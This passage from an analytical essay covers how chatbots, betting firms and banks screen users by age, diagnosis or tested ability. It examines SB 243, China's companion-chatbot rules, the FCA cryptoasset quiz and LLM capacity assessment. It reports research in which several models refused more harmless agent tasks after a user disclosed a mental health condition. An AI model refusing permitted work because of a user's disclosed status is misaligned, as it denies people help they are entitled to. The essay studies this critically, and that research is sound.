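Human review makes sense when the danger is rare, because false flags could otherwise send many alarming messages to friends and relatives. The reviewers decide whether the conversation may indicate a serious danger, not whether the user can make her own decisions. That seems appropriate for an alert, but it would not be enough if OpenAI used the same review to lock her account. An hour is also a long time after an overdose, so the alert cannot replace an ambulance.

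### Legal duties in California and China

OpenAI chose to offer Trusted Contact, but some responses to distress are now compulsory. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), usually called SB 243, regulates companion chatbots. China's rules on human-like interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. The Tokyo law firm City-Yuwa has translated them in full in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

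| | California | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Services covered | Chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship | Services that imitate a human personality and provide continuing emotional interaction |
| What triggers a response | The user expresses suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm | Extreme mood swings, a serious financial loss, or clear signs of danger to life or health |
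| Required response | Refer the user to a crisis service | Calming content and encouragement to seek help; in the more serious cases, assistance and a message to a guardian or emergency contact |
| Signs of dependence | No specific duty | A prominent reminder that the content comes from AI |
| Break reminders | Every three hours, for known minors | Every two hours of continuous use, for everyone |

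An operator in California may not let its chatbot engage with users unless it has a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include a crisis referral, and the operator must publish the protocol's details. The referral is a mild intervention, since an adult who sees a hotline number after mentioning suicide keeps all her choices. The law can therefore require it without anyone having assessed her.

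From July 2027, operators must also report every year how many referrals they made. The law requires them to use "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts, but Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* notes that the law gives no guidance on what these are. The reports need not show how many of the referred users were in danger, or how many users in danger the operators missed.

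SB 243 may also encourage operators to intervene too often. Someone injured by a violation can sue for her actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. An unnecessary referral is not a violation, so a cautious operator has an incentive to set a low threshold. This does little harm if the operator only shows a crisis line number. If it also ended the conversation, which the law does not require, users flagged by mistake would lose something they wanted and have no remedy under SB 243.

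China's rules require more. When a provider discovers that a user is having extreme mood swings, it must promptly generate content that calms them and encourages them to seek help. If it discovers that the user faces or has suffered a serious financial loss, or that the user clearly shows their life or health is in danger, for example from suicide, it must intervene and promptly contact their guardian or emergency contact. Providers must require users to supply information such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact when they register.

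An adult in China therefore cannot avoid the alert by never nominating anyone, as a ChatGPT user can. The difference matters most when money is involved. Suppose a man tells a companion app that he has lost most of his savings on shares. He may be calm and may have fully understood the risk. Read literally, the rule still requires the provider to contact his sister, if he named her, which makes the alert a reaction to an outcome. The clause may be aimed at fraud, where a quick call from a relative could stop a second payment, but that purpose is not stated.

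The duty to contact someone is easier to defend in an emergency that threatens the user's life. It resembles the medical exception, although that exception covers treating a patient, not informing relatives. The rules also require providers to protect privacy while identifying users at risk. A provider could protect privacy by disclosing as little as OpenAI does in its alerts.

The final rules retreat somewhat from the closer supervision proposed in the draft. The Decoder's *China proposes rules to combat AI companion addiction* reported that the draft would have required providers to assess users' emotional states and levels of dependence. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* adds that providers would have had to pass cases involving suicide or self-harm to human operators. The final provision on crises does not mention human operators,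 and it applies when a provider "discovers" the danger.

But a provider cannot safely remain ignorant of risks to its users, because the rules require it to identify them promptly and its safety assessment must cover how it recognises users in extreme situations. Xinhua (2026), the Chinese state news agency, describes the rules as requiring platforms to detect emotional distress. In practice this means monitoring the conversations of every user, the great majority of whom are not in distress.

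The Chinese rules on dependence are milder than their reputation as anti-addiction measures suggests. A provider that notices signs of excessive dependence has to remind the user, for instance in a pop-up window, that he is talking to an AI, but he can dismiss the reminder and continue. In the full translation, the two-hour reminder applies to anyone who uses the service continuously for that long, so it involves no judgement about the individual, although Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) presents it as another measure for dependent users. The rules also forbid providers from encouraging dependence by flattering users excessively, which restricts only the company.

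In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, 辛 (2026) argues that laws in California and New York leave users to decide what relationship they want with an AI and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China's draft rules start from users' vulnerability. The final texts partly support this contrast. SB 243 requires intervention only when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, whereas the Chinese rules also cover mood, money and attachment. Still, the Chinese rules do not treat every vulnerable adult as unable to decide, since most of the responses they require are reminders and offers of help.

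The Chinese lawyers 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, object that the rules identify vulnerable groups by a single criterion, and propose adding users' mental condition. This could direct help to people whom an age category misses. But it would also create a status for adults with mental health conditions, and providers would have to ask for diagnoses or predict them. The least harmful version would use the category only to offer extra support, which the user could decline.

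### What happens when a user discloses a condition

A chatbot that refuses to book a flight because the user once mentioned depression is probably reasoning from status, since the request itself cannot explain the refusal. A refusal to answer a request about suicide is harder to classify, because the chatbot may be responding to the request. Researchers can test for reasoning from status by giving a model the same task with and without the user's disclosure.

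In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) tested eight models as agents that could use tools to carry out tasks with several steps. The tasks came from AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious tasks and harmless counterparts. Each model received 176 harmless tasks under three conditions: the task alone; the task with a short biography of a project coordinator who likes reading, films and travel; and the task with the same biography ending in the sentence "I have a mental health condition."

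An automated judge counted a task as refused if the model refused at any point while working on it. The table gives the refusal rates on the harmless tasks for five of the models.

| Model | Task only | With biography | With biography and disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 13.1% | 15.9% |
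| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

Opus 4.5 shows the largest effect. It refused 49 tasks with no biography, 67 with the biography and 81 with both the biography and the disclosure. The ordinary biography accounts for 18 of the 32 extra refusals. Watching films is no reason to think a person is less able to decide, so most of the increase cannot come from status reasoning about mental health. Perhaps the model becomes more cautious when it receives any personal information, or the biography makes the task look odd.

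The other 14 refusals followed the disclosure. Yildirim tested eight models, and after correction for multiple comparisons, the disclosure did not significantly raise refusals of harmless tasks in any of them. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance if only one model had been tested, but with eight, one may well show a large difference by luck.

The task completion results are somewhat more suggestive. All eight models did worse on the harmless tasks after the disclosure than with the biography alone, by 0.7 to 6.2 percentage points. If the disclosure made no difference and the models' results were independent, all eight would do worse in only about one in 256 experiments. The results are not fully independent, since every model received the same tasks, and none of the individual declines was significant after the correction. The consistent direction is still a reason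 to repeat the experiment with more tasks.

Yildirim also tested other disclosures on three of the models. Neither "I have a chronic health condition" nor "I have a physical disability" significantly changed performance on the harmless tasks compared with the biography alone. The mental health sentence significantly lowered performance for DeepSeek 3.2 and Sonnet 4.5, by 3.6 and 5.0 points. The main experiment found the same falls, but they were not significant there because the correction covered eight models instead of three. DeepSeek also did significantly worse with the mental health sentence than with the one about chronic illness, which is some evidence that mental health has a special, though small, effect on that model.

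Even a clear effect could have several explanations. Yildirim suggests that a model may treat the disclosure as a sign of vulnerability and apply stricter safeguards, that particular words may trigger a safety filter, or that the biography may distract the model from its instructions. A model might also refuse because it associates mental illness with danger to other people, which would be prejudice but not a judgement that the user is unable to make decisions. This explanation is more plausible than usual here because each harmless task resembles a malicious one. Researchers could separate the explanations by using tasks that nobody could mistake for misuse, such as booking a dental appointment, and by asking the model to explain each refusal, though the reason it gives might not be the real one.

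A high refusal rate on requests about an illness is weak evidence of status reasoning. *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) tested models on queries related to eating disorders, and an automated detector classified 64.30 per cent of the responses as total refusals and only 0.24 per cent as partial ones. The models may be refusing too much, but because the requests concerned the condition itself, a model could refuse them for their content, whoever was asking.

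Yildirim's experiment placed the disclosure immediately before each task. Many chatbots can now use information from a user's earlier conversations. If a stored diagnosis affects how they handle unrelated tasks, a woman who mentioned her depression once could get worse help with her spreadsheets months after she had recovered. She would have no reason to connect the two, and so no reason to ask the company to delete the stored information.

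## Whether ability can be tested at scale

A service could test each person's ability when they make a decision, instead of restricting people by category. A 20-minute MacCAT-T interview with each of a million users would take more than 330,000 hours. A test for everyone would have to be much shorter, or software would have to run it.

### The quiz for cryptoasset investors

Britain already has a mass test. Firms that promote cryptoassets to ordinary investors must assess whether the product is appropriate for each customer before they process an order. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, introduced this rule in 2023 and let firms delay applying it until January 2024. The assessment is typically a multiple-choice quiz, and a firm must not let a customer invest if her answers suggest the product is inappropriate for her.

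A new customer also receives a risk warning with her name in it, declares what kind of investor she is, and waits at least 24 hours before the firm can show her an offer she can act on. If she fails the quiz twice in a row, the firm must lock her out for at least another 24 hours, and it may not reuse the questions when she returns.

The FCA's *COBS 10 Annex 4 Assessing appropriateness* (2023) lists twelve matters that the questions should cover, including the chance of losing all the money, the difficulty of selling in a bad market, the danger of losing the private keys that control the assets, and the limits of the compensation scheme.

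The regulator then visited a sample of firms. According to the FCA's *Assessing firms’ compliance with ‘back end’ cryptoasset financial promotions rules* (2024), some quizzes were easy to pass without understanding anything, because the wrong answers were obviously silly, "all of the above" was correct whenever it appeared, or the right answer was always much longer than the wrong ones. Some firms asked customers to rate their own knowledge and gave them points for claiming to have a lot. Most firms let customers pass with one or more wrong answers, even if the mistakes showed they had misunderstood a basic risk.

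Suppose a quiz has ten questions with three plausible answers each, and the pass mark is eight. Someone who guesses every answer has about a 0.3 per cent chance of passing. If one answer to each question is obviously wrong, her chance rises to 5.5 per cent. At those odds, she has about a two-in-three chance of passing within twenty attempts, which would take less than three weeks with the minimum lockouts. Some firms allowed unlimited attempts, although most had longer lockouts for repeated failures and some eventually shut customers out permanently.

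The FCA recommends "key" questions that a customer must answer correctly whatever her total score. This is closer to the Mental Capacity Act, under which a person who lacks one of the four abilities cannot make up for it with the others. The FCA also praises a firm that set a separate quiz for each of two types of asset, which makes the test more specific to the decision. But a customer who passes can presumably buy that type of asset days later without taking the quiz again.

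### Which abilities the quiz tests

The quiz mainly tests understanding, one of the four abilities in the Act, and does so only weakly, because recognising a correct sentence is easier than explaining it. It hardly tests retention, since a customer can answer a few minutes after reading the risk summary. She communicates her decision by tapping a button, which almost anyone who has got that far can do.

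The quiz does not test whether she can use or weigh the information. She may know that she could lose everything without having considered that this includes next month's rent. The investor declaration comes closer to testing this, because it is supposed to limit an ordinary investor to 10 per cent of her net assets in high-risk products. But she supplies the figures herself, and some firms' screens prompted customers to change a figure that did not fit.

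The quiz also measures what a customer knows today, whereas the Act's test is what she can understand after a suitable explanation. The regulator criticises firms for teaching customers during the quiz, though it lets them provide information beforehand. This restriction is reasonable in a test of knowledge, but it means a customer who fails may just not have read about cryptoassets yet.

Still, this is closer to a functional test than anything else in common use online. Customers of any age or diagnosis can invest if they answer correctly and have to wait if they do not. The regulator's review focused on how firms designed their quizzes, so it does not establish that customers who pass make better-informed decisions than those who fail. Firms found even a crude quiz hard to introduce. The FCA's *Firms’ preparations to comply with the cryptoasset financial promotions regime* reports that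 the cooling-off period and the assessment were among the rules they struggled with most.

### Rules made for one person

Some legal scholars think machine-learning predictions could replace both status categories and tests of ability. Coglianese explains in *Moving Toward Personalized Law* that rules generalise so that officials don't have to judge people individually. If machine learning makes individual judgements easy, governments have less need to generalise.

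*The Death of Rules and Standards* (Casey and Niblett, 2017) describes how this might work. Lawmakers have traditionally chosen between a rule, such as a speed limit of 30 miles an hour, and a standard, such as a duty to drive carefully. The rule is clear but sometimes wrong for the circumstances. The standard fits the circumstances, but drivers can't be sure what it requires. Casey and Niblett predict a third form, the micro-directive, in which lawmakers would set a goal and machines would turn it into a simple command for each situation.

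Ben-Shahar and Porat (2021), in *Personalized Law*, extend the idea to differences between people, including the age at which they may do certain things. Ben-Shahar (2022), in *What Is Personalized Law?*, suggests that the age of capacity to drive, buy alcohol or fly a plane could vary with a personal safety score, predicted from someone's traits and social interactions. He argues that this would not treat people as members of a group, because the system would give little weight to each of many factors, making each person "a pool of one".

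Each person might get a unique rule, but the system would still derive it from what happened to other people with similar traits. Suppose 1,000 people aged 17 want to open a trading account, and half of them are unable to make the decision. A classifier uses their school results, spending and online habits to divide them into three groups.

| Predicted chance of inability | Members | Unable to decide | Able to decide |
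| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 300 | 270 | 30 |
| Middle | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Low | 300 | 30 | 270 |

An age limit of 18 would restrict all 1,000, including 500 who can decide. A rule that restricted only the high and middle groups would wrongly restrict 230 people and miss 30, about half as many errors. Schauer would probably approve of this improvement. But the 30 able members of the high group would be restricted without anyone asking them anything, like an able patient on the geriatric ward. Dividing the users into a thousand groups would reduce the errors further without changing this.

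One way to tell whether a system measures ability is to imagine two people with the same data, only one of whom can make the decision. If the system must give them the same score, it is judging them by a category, however narrow. Some personal data would pass this test. For example, a user's explanation of what she could lose is evidence of her ability, because she would probably have explained it differently if she had not understood it. Her school results and her friends' spending are not evidence of this kind.

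It also matters what the system predicts. According to Mayson, a legal scholar who has written about the book, personalised law moves from rules that prescribe specific conduct toward rules that prescribe a social outcome, such as a target level of risk. Eidenmueller (2022), in *Why Personalized Law?*, argues that its most natural justification is welfarist, which means judging laws by their effects on people's well-being. A driving licence can reasonably depend on predicted accidents, since accidents can harm other people. But if a company predicts a customer's losses and restricts her for her own good, it is taking the outcome approach before she has made a choice. A customer who fully understands a risky investment may get a worse score than one who buys government bonds without understanding them.

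To predict ability instead of testing it, a company would need to train its system on people whose ability someone had already tested. Prediction therefore cannot replace functional assessment and would reproduce its mistakes. Ben-Shahar himself says that laws protecting mental health are hard to personalise because the information is sensitive and difficult to verify.

A personal score would also lack the certainty of an ordinary age limit. If a teenager's age of capacity were 17 years and four months in March and 19 in June, she could neither plan around it nor easily challenge it. Kohn (2026), a scholar of elder law, argues that rejecting all age-based distinctions among adults would hinder efficient and effective policy. She would keep those substantially related to important objectives. Porat says in the University of Chicago Law School's *What If We Each Had Our Own Laws?* (2022) that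 any personalisation has to be gradual and start where the data about people's differences are especially reliable.

### Software that assesses capacity

Researchers have begun to compare software with clinicians in assessing capacity itself. *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on the records of 234 adults whom Turkish courts had sent to a hospital for assessment between 2018 and 2024. A board of three specialists had examined each person and recommended full guardianship, one of three other measures, or no guardianship. The researchers gave each model a short anonymous summary of each record, without the board's conclusion, along with the relevant articles of the Turkish Civil Code.

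The models' agreement with the boards, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.60 to 0.73. Gemini matched the board most often, in 86.3 per cent of cases. When asked again about a month later, the models gave the same answer in at least 94 per cent of cases.

These are good results, but a much simpler method would do nearly as well. The boards recommended full guardianship for 65.8 per cent of the people, so a program that always recommended it would have been right about two-thirds of the time. A program that used only the diagnosis would have done better. The boards recommended full guardianship for 102 of 112 people with dementia and 23 of 24 with moderate to severe intellectual disability. They recommended a legal adviser for 9 of 12 with mild intellectual disability, and no guardianship for 24 of 39 with no documented diagnosis. If these groups do not overlap, four rules based on diagnosis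 would match the boards in 158 of 187 cases, or 84 per cent. Choosing the rules after seeing the results inflates their accuracy, but the comparison shows how closely a model could match the boards by status reasoning alone.

Assessing ability matters most when a diagnosis does not settle the case, and the models did badly on some of these cases. For 27 people, the boards had recommended a measure for those who cannot manage because of old age, disability or serious illness. The models matched the board in only about 30 per cent of these cases, and mostly recommended full guardianship. Aydogan and colleagues suggest that the models gave too much weight to diagnostic labels and impairments and too little to the abilities people still had. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models, because this measure depends on the person's own request and the summaries did not record whether the person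 had made one.

A similar problem arises with findings about single decisions, where a model could agree closely with clinicians by using the outcome approach. *Capacity in vacuo*, an audit of 72 capacity assessments by a hospital psychiatry service, found that 6 of the 32 patients who agreed with the proposed intervention lacked capacity, as did 30 of the 40 who did not agree or whose choice was absent or undocumented. A program that classed every patient who agreed as capable and all the others as incapable would have matched the assessors in 56 cases, or 78 per cent.

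Researchers could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. They could give a model two records with the same diagnosis and refusal, where only one shows the patient explaining the risks correctly and applying them to himself. A model that assessed ability should reach different conclusions about the two records.

Software might also help a human assessor instead of replacing her. In a smaller part of the Turkish study, two forensic specialists reviewed 60 cases with and without a model's advice. They revised their first recommendation in 13.3 per cent of the unaided reviews and 6.7 per cent of the aided ones. The advice may have made the specialists more accurate at the first attempt, or only less willing to reconsider. They also reviewed the cases unaided first, so practice may explain some of the difference.

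Research on psychiatric symptoms suggests that models working only from text have difficulty assessing symptoms that must be observed. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* compared ten models with 108 early-career clinicians. The models read transcripts of three simulated interviews, while the clinicians watched the recordings. The best models scored higher than 64 per cent of the clinicians. The models were more likely to mark a symptom as impossible to assess, especially if it had to be observed, whereas the clinicians tended to find symptoms that were not there. In a capacity test, "impossible to assess" is a useful answer if it leads to another question, but the software would do harm by counting it as a failure.

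A company should not rely on a model's own statements of doubt either. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) studied judgements about support for people with neurodevelopmental disorders. The models rated themselves higher for intellectual humility than human experts did, but these ratings were unrelated to how consistent their decisions were.

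The Turkish study therefore supports a narrow use, in which a model reads specialists' findings about adults whose capacity a court already has reason to doubt and suggests a recommendation for other specialists to check. Of the 234 people, only about six had major depression, one had a substance-use disorder, and none was a minor. The models did not question anyone, and the boards were recommending guardianship, which covers far more than one decision. The results do not show whether a chatbot company's software can assess a distressed user's decision to resign.

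### A check in conversation

But a chatbot could ask better questions than those in a quiz. Suppose a 45-year-old man with £25,000 in savings tells his bank's chatbot to put £20,000 of it into one cryptoasset. The purchase is lawful, and nothing suggests he is unable to decide.

The chatbot first tells him in plain language that the price could fall to nothing, that he might not be able to sell when he wants to, and that nobody will compensate him if the investment does badly. It then asks him to explain in his own words what could go wrong. If he replies that the bank would refund him, the chatbot corrects this, perhaps with an example, and asks again. This tests whether he understands once he has been helped, as the Act requires.

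Next, the chatbot asks what he would do if the £20,000 were gone by Christmas. He might say that he has a secure job and no children, and could save it again in four years. Or he might say that this will not happen because his brother-in-law knows the founder. If he gives the second answer, he may not believe that the risk applies to him, even though he has repeated it back. The chatbot could then ask what would happen if his brother-in-law were wrong. If he can answer, he is using the information, even if he is still optimistic.

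A few minutes later, the chatbot asks him to confirm the amount and the main risk, which is a light test of retention. If he can, it places the order. As with the request for a fasting plan, it may advise against the purchase but must not treat an odd reason, such as wanting to impress his brother-in-law, as evidence that he lacks capacity.

If he can't answer, the bank knows only that he has not yet shown he understands. It could offer a simpler explanation, a phone call with a member of staff, or another attempt the next day. One failed conversation is far from proof that he cannot manage his savings.

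### Objections to testing everyone

The most obvious objection to a universal check is that it makes every adult prove a capacity that is meant to be presumed, even when nobody has a reason to doubt it. Suppose that 10,000 customers take the check and 500 of them are unable to decide. If 80 per cent of those 500 fail, and 5 per cent of the other 9,500 do, the check is failed by 400 people who are unable to decide and 475 who are able. More than half of the people who fail could therefore have made the decision.

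A defender can reply that a check for everyone singles nobody out, and that cryptoasset investors already have to take one. This is a good answer to the objection that the check is insulting, but it doesn't address the 475 errors. Those are easier to accept if people who fail only get another explanation and wait a day. The check should also apply only to decisions that are costly and hard to reverse, because bank customers questioned about every £50 payment would soon learn to type whatever ended the questions.

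The check is also intrusive. To find out whether the man can weigh the risk, the chatbot has to ask about his job, his family and his plans, and the bank could later use the answers to sell him a loan or refuse him one. A multiple-choice quiz avoids this because it doesn't cover what the loss would mean to him. The bank could reduce the harm by deleting his answers and recording only whether he passed, but he would then have little evidence if he wanted to challenge a failure.

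Coaching is harder to deal with. A fraudster who has persuaded the man to invest can dictate his answers over the phone or have another chatbot write them. Questions about the man's own circumstances make this more difficult, but a fraudster who has talked to him for weeks probably knows what they are. Some coaching is good, however. If the man's daughter spends an evening explaining the risks and he then passes, she has given him the help that the Act is meant to encourage. Checking his answers alone may not distinguish her help from the fraudster's, so a bank would still need separate protection against fraud.

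Companies may also coach customers. The FCA's findings on leading questions suggest that a firm will be tempted to help customers pass if it earns money when they do. A chatbot can do this more subtly than a badly written quiz, for instance by accepting "I suppose I could lose it" from a customer who plainly thinks he won't. A regulator could send in testers who pretend to misunderstand a key risk, and count how many pass.

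A conversational check may favour people who write well. A fluent customer can write a convincing paragraph about volatility without having thought about his rent, while someone writing in her second language may answer "money gone, I work more". Her answer is better evidence that she has weighed the risk, but software trained on educated people's explanations might score it lower. Letting people speak, use their own language or answer with pictures would help. The company would also have to test the check on people whom skilled interviewers had found to understand the decision, and compare failure rates between groups. If able second-language speakers failed three times as often as able native speakers, the check would be placing an extra burden on them because of how they write.

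## Whether automated screening drifts toward status

Nothing stops a company from questioning its users as the bank's chatbot does. Of the systems described so far, though, only the cryptoasset quiz comes close, and British firms use it because the regulator makes them. One explanation is that screening large numbers of people pushes companies toward the status approach, whatever they intend. The argument has five premises:

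1. The public, the courts and legislators blame companies for harm to identifiable groups, such as children.
2. A company has to act on all its users without inquiring into any of them individually.
3. What it can observe about so many people is mostly signs that they belong to a category.
4. Missing someone who needed protection costs the company more than restricting someone who did not.
5. A company applies its restrictions to accounts, not to particular decisions.

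Therefore, automated screening systems converge on category rules.

The conclusion also assumes that companies will choose the cheapest method and that regulators will let them. The FCA did not let cryptoasset firms do this, so the argument describes at most a pressure toward status, which may be stronger in some industries than in others.

### Blame for harm to children

Plenty of evidence shows that people blame companies for harm to children. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens while it faced a series of lawsuits over the harm or deaths of young people, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026). In August, Ambrose's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, counted nearly 100 state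 bills on chatbots. Campaigners also test chatbots with children in mind. Republic World's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT for Teens, Promising a More Age-Appropriate Chatbot* reports that researchers from a watchdog group had posed as vulnerable teenagers and got detailed plans for drug use and calorie-restricted diets. The same answers would probably have attracted less attention if the researchers had posed as 35-year-olds.

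However, the best-known lawsuit is about particular conversations. Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discussed methods with him. The same replies could have harmed a suicidal 30-year-old. The Indian Express' *Why ChatGPT is launching a teen version with stronger safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI later acknowledged that some of its protections could become less reliable in long conversations, which adults also have. The most direct remedy would be to give better replies to anyone in danger, which would not require a rule about age.

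Age still matters to companies because parents, journalists and legislators describe the harm in terms of age, and a company can show them a version for teenagers. Once that version exists, people blame the company for whatever goes wrong in it. Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that the promised guardrails were not working when the Youth AI Safety Institute tested them. OpenAI can answer that criticism by tightening the rules for teenagers, which makes the age category matter more.

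Companies also face blame for being too strict. Storyboard18's *Sam Altman hits back at Elon Musk’s ChatGPT warning* reports that in January 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Elon Musk that Musk sometimes complained that ChatGPT was too restrictive and at other times claimed it was too relaxed. Blame for harm to children will therefore lead to broad restrictions only if it hurts a company more than complaints about strictness do.

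### What a company can find out

A video service may have no practical way to question its viewers, but a chatbot is already talking with the user and can easily ask another question. Betting companies employ staff who contact customers. For chatbot providers and betting companies, acting without an individual inquiry is partly a choice.

They have some reasons for it. Users can lie, especially once they learn which answers work. A company that asks may also learn something it then has to act on. If a customer tells a betting company that he is gambling with his children's school fees, the company cannot later claim it did not know.

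Some of the signals a company already has are about the decision itself. Suppose a man asks a chatbot to help him move his pension into a scheme "because the government guarantees it", when it does not. He has misunderstood something important about the decision, whatever his age or health. But most users don't give reasons unless asked. A classifier is also easier to train on categories such as age, because the company can check its predictions against passports, while no document records who understood a decision. So premise 3 is more convincing as a claim about what companies can verify than as one about what they can observe.

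A company may also disregard evidence it has about a decision. Altman wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (September 2025) that ChatGPT should help an adult who asks for help with a fictional story that depicts a suicide, but would not discuss suicide with a teenager, even in creative writing. Both users could make it equally clear that they were writing fiction, but OpenAI chose a category rule and planned to act on this only for the adult.

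### What mistakes cost the company

In the same post, Altman wrote that "if there is doubt, we'll play it safe", by which he meant treating the user as under 18. He accepted that asking adults for identification would compromise their privacy, but thought the tradeoff worthwhile. He was weighing users' interests against one another. But a company also has its own costs, which can lead it to restrict many more people than users' interests would justify.

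A hypothetical chatbot company has a million users, and its classifier divides them into four groups. Each wrongly restricted adult costs the company £5 in complaints and lost business. Each minor the classifier misses costs £45 on average, because a few lead to expensive lawsuits.

| Chance that a user is a minor | Minors in the group | Adults in the group | Cost of leaving the group alone | Cost of restricting it |
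| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 70,000 | 30,000 | £3,150,000 | £150,000 |
| 30% | 30,000 | 70,000 | £1,350,000 | £350,000 |
| 15% | 30,000 | 170,000 | £1,350,000 | £850,000 |
| 2% | 12,000 | 588,000 | £540,000 | £2,940,000 |

The company saves money by restricting everyone except the 2 per cent group, so it restricts 270,000 adults. If a missed minor cost it only £5, it would restrict just the 70 per cent group, which contains 30,000 adults.

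The formula used for the video service gives the same result when the company's costs replace the harm to users. If missing a minor costs the company £45 instead of £5, the threshold for restricting someone falls from 50 per cent to 10 per cent.

Suppose that missing a minor harms users three times as much as wrongly restricting an adult. A company that cared only about its users would set the threshold at 25 per cent and not restrict the 15 per cent group. This company restricts the 170,000 adults in that group to protect itself from lawsuits about the 30,000 minors.

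Adults who object can push the threshold back up. If one wrongly restricted adult in twenty cancels a subscription worth £200 a year, the average cost of a wrongful restriction rises by £10, and the threshold rises to 25 per cent. Free users may bring in advertising revenue. According to its help page, OpenAI shows no ads in accounts it places in the teenage version, so it may lose revenue even on an adult who never notices the restriction.

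A quick appeal, by contrast, lowers the threshold. If most wrongly restricted adults could prove their age in a minute and carry on, each mistake might cost the company only £2, and the threshold would fall to about 4 per cent. Appeals can therefore help the people who use them while making the company more willing to restrict people.

It is unclear how strongly such costs influence OpenAI. The Decoder relayed a 12 per cent error rate for minors, which is high for a company that prefers to restrict users when in doubt, unless its classifier is poor. Betting companies may have the opposite incentive, since they profit from customers who lose heavily. Without pressure from the regulator, they would probably restrict fewer people.

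Unequal costs also do not favour status over the other approaches, because they give a company reason to make whatever rule it already has catch more people. A betting site that fears fines can lower the loss at which it checks a customer, and a bank that fears lawsuits can make its quiz harder to pass. Premise 4 helps explain why a category rule catches so many people, but not why a company would choose one.

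### Restrictions on a whole account

Many restrictions cover less than a whole account. A chatbot can decline a single request, and Britain's £2 stake limit for young adults applies only to online slots. But when a company stores a restriction as an account setting, it has a reason to base the restriction on something that stays the same from one decision to the next, such as the user's age. A user's understanding may differ between a question about a film and one about a loan.

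A company could store the result of a functional test in the same way. If a customer failed a quiz about cryptoassets and her bank then barred her from its other investments, the bank would have turned a finding about one decision into a status, as English law once did with the Court of Protection's patients.

Appeals do not usually stop automated screening from drifting toward status, because the reviewer checks only whether the user belongs to the category. They would count against the drift argument only if the reviewer could consider the user's ability.

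The research on doctors suggests that human assessors also fall back on categories. But a patient whose doctor dismisses her because of her diagnosis may find another who listens, while a user has no second chance with a service that applies the same threshold to everybody. On the other hand, a company that measures its errors can correct them for all its users in one update, whereas a hospital would have to change the habits of each doctor.

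### The systems compared

The table applies the four questions to the main systems examined so far.

| System | What triggers it? | How many decisions does it cover? | How long does it last? | What evidence lifts it? | Approach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT for Teens | A stated or predicted age under 18 | Requests on certain topics, across the account | Until 18 or a new prediction | Proof of age | Status |
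| £2 stake limit | A verified age of 18 to 24 | Stakes on online slots | Until 25 | A corrected date of birth | Status |
| Financial risk assessment | High net deposits, then signs of debt | Those the company decides to limit | Until the company is satisfied | Probably evidence that the debt is wrong, settled or minor | Mostly outcome |
| Behavioural monitoring of gamblers | Indicators of harm | From bonus offers to the whole account | Until the company is satisfied | Evidence that the company misread the behaviour | Mixed |
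| Self-exclusion | The customer's own request | All bets with the company | The period he chose | None | None of the three |
| Crisis referral in California | Talk of suicide or self-harm | None | One message | Nothing to lift | No restriction |
| Crisis alert in China | A serious financial loss or clear danger to life or health | None, but a guardian or contact hears about it | One alert | Nothing to lift | Mixed trigger, no restriction |
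| Cryptoasset quiz | Wrong answers about the product | Buying that type of asset | At least 24 hours after two failures | A pass | Mostly functional |

Only ChatGPT for Teens clearly fits the argument that automated screening drifts toward status. The £2 limit is also a status rule, but the government imposed it and companies apply it to ages they have verified, so neither companies' fear of lawsuits nor a shortage of evidence explains it. Behavioural monitoring fits the argument only when a company uses it to label a customer a problem gambler.

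Other large services treat minors much as ChatGPT does. Biometric Update describes OpenAI's age prediction as the same kind of model that YouTube uses, and Republic World likens the automatic placement of minors to Instagram's teen accounts. This is some evidence of convergence, although the companies may have copied one another or prepared for the same laws. The evidence also concerns only age, which is unusually suited to a category rule because the law already draws a line at 18, and companies have no comparable line for addiction or distress.

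### Evidence of change over time

Drift would mean that a system had become more status-based over time, so a comparison of current systems cannot establish it. Among the systems in the table, ChatGPT's changes are the best documented. Before January 2026, OpenAI gave extra safeguards to users who said at sign-up that they were under 18. Age prediction then extended these safeguards to people who had said they were older, and in August the company added further protections for the same category.

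On 30 October OpenAI announced another change, under which ChatGPT will narrow its answers about weapons and security systems for users it classifies as teenagers, even in chats that seem harmless (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards*, 2026). The company expected to start within weeks.

This change is the clearest movement toward status. If a 16-year-old asks how a burglar alarm detects movement, for a physics project, her innocent purpose will now count for less and her age for more. But a limit on information about weapons is probably meant at least partly to protect other people. To that extent, OpenAI is not judging her incapable of making decisions about her own life. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that other limits apply "regardless of a user's age", so OpenAI was also tightening its ordinary product restrictions.

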